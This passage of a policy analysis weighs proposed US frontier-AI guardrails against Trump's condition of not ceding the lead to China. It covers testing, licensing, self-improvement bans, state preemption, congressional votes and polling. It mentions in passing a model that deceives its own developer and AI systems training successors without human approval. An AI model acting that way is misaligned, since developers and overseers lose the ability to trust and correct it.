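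The bill restricts release outside the company, so researchers could keep using the model while officials tested it. Under the earlier delay formula, a release test stops about a tenth of research. A 60-day test would therefore delay the United States by about six days, which easily meets Trump's condition.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", though it does not require government tests before release. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. These orders could cover training and internal use as well as release. The secretary would have to justify an order at a hearing if the company asked for one, and the company could appeal to a federal court.

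Together, the two orders could stop work on a model for 135 days, longer than a 120-day lead. But an order would apply to only one developer. If a second American company were a month behind that developer, the country would lose only about a month of its lead.

Trump has a reason to like this power, because his own commerce secretary would hold it. It would also replace the kind of private warning he described to Douthat. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary would have to give reasons for each order.

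Trahan is rewriting the bill to cover recursive self-improvement and near misses. The new version would let the government pause a model whenever a developer "fails to adequately mitigate catastrophic risk". Officials would no longer have to show imminent danger, so they could act earlier and more often. This would improve safety but make the bill harder to defend under Trump's condition.

### Licensing

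Under licensing, a company would need the government's permission to sell a model, so a model that did badly in tests could not go on sale. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing body for advanced AI in a 2023 framework. The FRONTIER Act licenses only the evaluators. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) expects the new Congress to pass something tougher, with "mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models".

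Whether approval met the condition would depend on when companies had to get it and how long officials took. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application. If AI officials took that long before each release, companies might lose about 30 days of research. If companies had to wait ten months before training, and half their research stopped during that time, they would lose 150 days, which is more than the lead.

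Even the first version would hurt sales. Customers abroad could buy new Chinese models immediately but would wait ten months for American ones, so the United States could develop better models and still fall far behind China in sales. A licensing law that gave officials 30 days to decide would avoid most of these losses, although they might then approve models before they had time to understand them.

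### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A company's obligations under such a ban would depend almost entirely on how the law defined recursive self-improvement.

A narrow ban might forbid an AI system from designing, training and deploying its successor without human approval. This would restrict companies little while people still direct the work, and would become a serious constraint only when a company was ready to hand all of that work to AI.

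A broad ban would forbid any use of AI in AI research. METR's estimates suggest that, without AI's help, Anthropic would work at 1.2 times its old pace instead of 2 times, which is 40% slower. If every American company slowed by that much and Chinese ones did not, a 120-day lead would be gone in ten months, and after two years the United States would be almost six months behind.

Officials would also have trouble enforcing either version, because an AI model does much the same thing when it writes software for a bank as when it writes software to train another model. The narrow ban is still worth considering because it would target the step that Amodei and others fear most, and it would fail Trump's condition only if Chinese developers took that step themselves and succeeded.

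### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much stricter bill in September. According to Reason, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The main objection, which Reason makes in its headline, is that the list of traits would cover models people already use.

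The ban on superintelligence alone would not hold the United States back until a company came close to building it, but the pause would affect the country immediately. If the pause stopped all frontier research, a 120-day lead would be gone after 120 days, and after two years the United States would be far behind by almost any standard.

Supporters can reply that a race to build a superintelligence nobody can control is not worth winning, but that is an argument for rejecting Trump's condition. The act could meet the condition only if China accepted the same ban and inspectors could verify compliance.

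The act has unusual potential allies. Janssen (2026) reports in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* that the backlash against AI is uniting people who agree on little else. Bannon was chief strategist in Trump's first term.

| Guardrail | Example | Effect on US frontier research | Meets Trump's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety rules | California's SB 243, GUARD Act | None | Yes |
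| Transparency and incident reports | SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act | Probably a few days a year | Yes |
| Security for model weights | FRONTIER Act | Slight delay, but protects the lead | Yes |
| Testing before release | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | About 6 days for a 60-day test | Yes |
| Licensing | Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework | 30 to 150 days for a ten-month review | Depends on the stage and the deadline |
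| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Casar's priority for 2027 | Almost none if narrow, 40% slower if broad | Only if narrow |
| Ban on superintelligence, with a pause | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stops most of it | No, unless China does the same |

Limits on data centres could slow American AI development more than most of these rules, even though they have little to do with dangerous models. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the computing capacity that American companies plan to add. Computing power is America's clearest advantage over China, so a president who applied the condition consistently would worry more about these local limits than about incident reports.

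### How the condition changes the argument

People who want a safety rule usually start with the harm it would prevent, but Trump's condition makes them start with its effect on the race with China. They have to show that the US would lose little ground under a rule nobody has tried yet, while opponents only have to raise a doubt. According to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, holds that regulation "helps China". The slogan doesn't specify how many months China would gain, which is the question that matters.

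The condition also favors rules that sound like national security measures. Trump's one order on frontier models was about hacking, and the FRONTIER Act would put an "Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security" in charge. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the bill as oversight that keeps pace "without undermining American innovation". The security framing is honest, since stolen weights and AI-designed weapons are security problems. But harms without an obvious foreign enemy, such as lost jobs or a model that deceives its own developer, may get less attention. Security agencies also tend to keep their tests secret.

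Limits on speed are the hardest guardrails to defend because they are meant to slow research. A supporter of Amodei's waiting period cannot claim that the US would lose no ground. They have to argue that the US lead is large enough to give some of it up, that China would slow down too, or, rejecting Trump's condition, that the danger is worse than coming second.

Some politicians want to redefine winning the AI race. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote in *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (2026) that if there is a race, "the finish line must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans". By that standard, a country could lead on every benchmark and still lose. Representative Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, took the more familiar view in *Trump sees the China threat* (July 2026), describing a race against China that depends on smart policy rather than government control.

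### Can a test with no measure block anything?

Because Trump's condition has no fixed measure, he could use it to block any rule he dislikes. An official could start from the 64-day US lead measured in November, assume that a 60-day release test stops all research, and conclude that the test would leave the country almost level with China. Another official could start from Trump's own figure of a one-year lead, count only the research that actually stops, and call the same test harmless.

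Trump's condition leaves a lot of room for guardrails on any reasonable reading, and setting a condition implies that he doesn't reject them all. With a lead of only 64 days, a test that used up six would still leave 58. Trump could sign the FRONTIER Act without contradicting anything he told Douthat.

Both points are right, and together they show that Trump's condition by itself rules out only long one-sided halts. Whether a milder guardrail meets it depends on whether the person applying the condition wants that guardrail.

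Congress could reduce this problem by passing a bill that requires the Commerce Department to estimate how many days of delay each major rule causes. The department would publish the estimate and its method, so opponents would have to dispute a number. It would be a bad idea for the bill to also suspend the rules automatically whenever the lead fell below, say, 30 days. That would satisfy Trump's condition, but it would remove the safeguards when the race was closest, which is when developers have the most reason to cut corners.

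### The votes in Congress

Before counting had finished, Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) reported that Democrats were on track for at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and more than 250 of the 435 House seats. Hashim thought they might reach 56 in the Senate and 261 in the House.

Those majorities are enough to pass a bill in the House but usually not in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats would have to win over four to six Republican senators. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each house to override him. If everyone voted, that would require 11 to 13 Republican senators and about 29 to 39 Republican representatives.

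Republicans have opposed Trump's side on AI before. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a larger bill, and Trahan recalls that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. But removing one provision is much easier than overriding a veto by a president of one's own party. Congress overrode Trump only once in his first term, on the annual defence bill. A safety rule attached to a must-pass bill would therefore be harder for Trump to stop than a standalone one.

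Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. He argues that the defeat will make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, that AI companies will soften their opposition to stay on good terms with Democrats, and that Trump might sign something "unthinkable a year ago". He adds that nothing is certain with Trump.

That timetable looks optimistic. All bills from the present Congress expire on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. New leaders can bring bills to the floor, but they still have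 to agree among themselves. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that the party will fracture because so many different kinds of Democrats won.

A law close to the FRONTIER Act seems more likely than one requiring approval for each model. It already has Republican sponsors, its costs are low, and Trump could say it met his condition.

Congress can also do a lot without a new law. Committees can demand a developer's safety records without the president's approval. On election night, the Democrat who will lead the House Oversight Committee issued a two-word statement, "Lawyer up." WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) tells companies to expect more congressional oversight and enforcement, and to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress.

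WilmerHale also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. This advice is sensible, but it weakens the approach Trump prefers, because his early-access order and the White House accord both depend on companies volunteering. If companies become afraid to make commitments, there will be a stronger case for a law that treats them all alike.

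### Preemption as a bargaining point

Trump wants a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and Democrats want enforceable federal rules. Obernolte and Trahan have been working on a deal that combines the two since June. Their first draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

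The two sponsors then narrowed their proposal. The June draft would have required state-licensed organisations to carry out audits twice a year and protected the auditors from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Under the July bill, the Commerce Department would license the evaluators, and the compliance audit would be annual. States could not impose their own duties on developers for transparency, audits or incident reporting on catastrophic risk. They would keep their laws protecting minors, rules for businesses that use AI, and general laws.

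The sponsors aim this clause at the three state laws described above, so California, New York and Illinois would give up the most. The clause would do little for the US lead, since filing one safety report instead of three would save lawyers more time than researchers. It would harm safety if the federal rules were weaker than the state laws or the administration chose not to enforce them. State attorneys general would provide some protection, because the bill lets them opt in to receive incident reports and seek penalties.

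Republicans control both houses until 3 January and could try to preempt state AI laws before then. WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) lists the annual defence bill among the year's remaining business. The White House tried to add a ban on such laws to last year's defence bill but failed, and Senate Democrats have even less reason to help now.

After January, delay will favour the Democrats. Trahan says that California will soon certify evaluators, that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act, and that legislators in other states are asking how far they can go. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a single federal standard, and they may press Trump to accept tougher duties to get it. Hashim expects preemption to be narrower than in the FRONTIER Act. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible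 but expects the patchwork of state laws to survive.

### What politicians, companies and campaigners did next

Trump's offer to work with Democrats did not persuade Trahan. On 1 December she wrote that his administration had argued "at every turn" that any guardrail would surrender the lead to China. Her description fits his December 2025 order and his remarks in May, but it leaves out what he told Douthat. Sanders went further in a Senate speech in early December, calling AI a "national emergency" and again urging a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

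Some Republicans are also looking for a position between a pause and no rules. Texas congressman Nathaniel Moran wrote an essay for the same Transformer series as Trahan. Its title, "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely", is close to Trump's own position.

AI companies moved towards common rules, at least in public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call the day after the broadcast, and Amodei repeated his request for safeguards on 30 November. Both steps suit companies that want any slowdown to apply to their rivals too.

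Gage counts $72.3 million spent before the vote by groups focused on AI, of which $44.4 million came from those favouring safety or other limits and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Two groups that wanted tighter rules, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. That record impresses politicians, but it is weak evidence that the money worked, because many candidates lost in such a one-sided election. Transformer describes a wave of new campaigns that hope to influence the Democrats.

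### What voters say when the question mentions China

No recent poll described here included a question on whether voters would accept a safeguard that left the United States slightly behind China. The closest question is from Gallup, which surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

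So most people wanted both, and a politician could accurately quote either number. The first question refers to slower development but not to a rival overtaking the United States. The second refers to other countries but leaves out the possible downsides of staying ahead.

| Poll | Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
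| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | Importance of the government competing with China | Slightly under half "extremely" or "very" important |
| Semafor report, September 2026 | Voters | Pace of AI development | Half said it was moving too fast |
| Tech.co report, October 2026 | Voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half opposed |
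| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | AI and data centres as a factor in their vote | 56% said crucial or major |

The AP-NORC poll is the most useful of the recent ones because it asked about several goals. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents its results, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the figures on China. People rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important. Competing with China scored much lower than human control, which suggests that many would choose control if they had to. This does not prove that they would, because some may assume that the US will stay ahead anyway.

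Small differences in wording and sample matter too. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of all adults in the AP-NORC poll the same month. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports opposition to "superintelligent" AI, but many people may now hear that as Trump's word for AI in general. The exit poll, which Gage cites, combined AI with data centres, so it also counted people angry about their electricity bills. That helps explain why 56% called AI a major factor even though Hashim concluded that it decided few votes.

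A pollster could probably get a majority for or against Trump's condition, depending on the wording. A large majority would say yes to "Should companies have to test powerful AI for dangers before selling it, even if that takes a month?" Most people would probably say no to "Should the government hold back American companies while China races ahead?" The first question is about testing before release and the second is about a halt that binds only American companies, so a voter could give both answers without contradiction. Trump's condition also treats the two policies differently.
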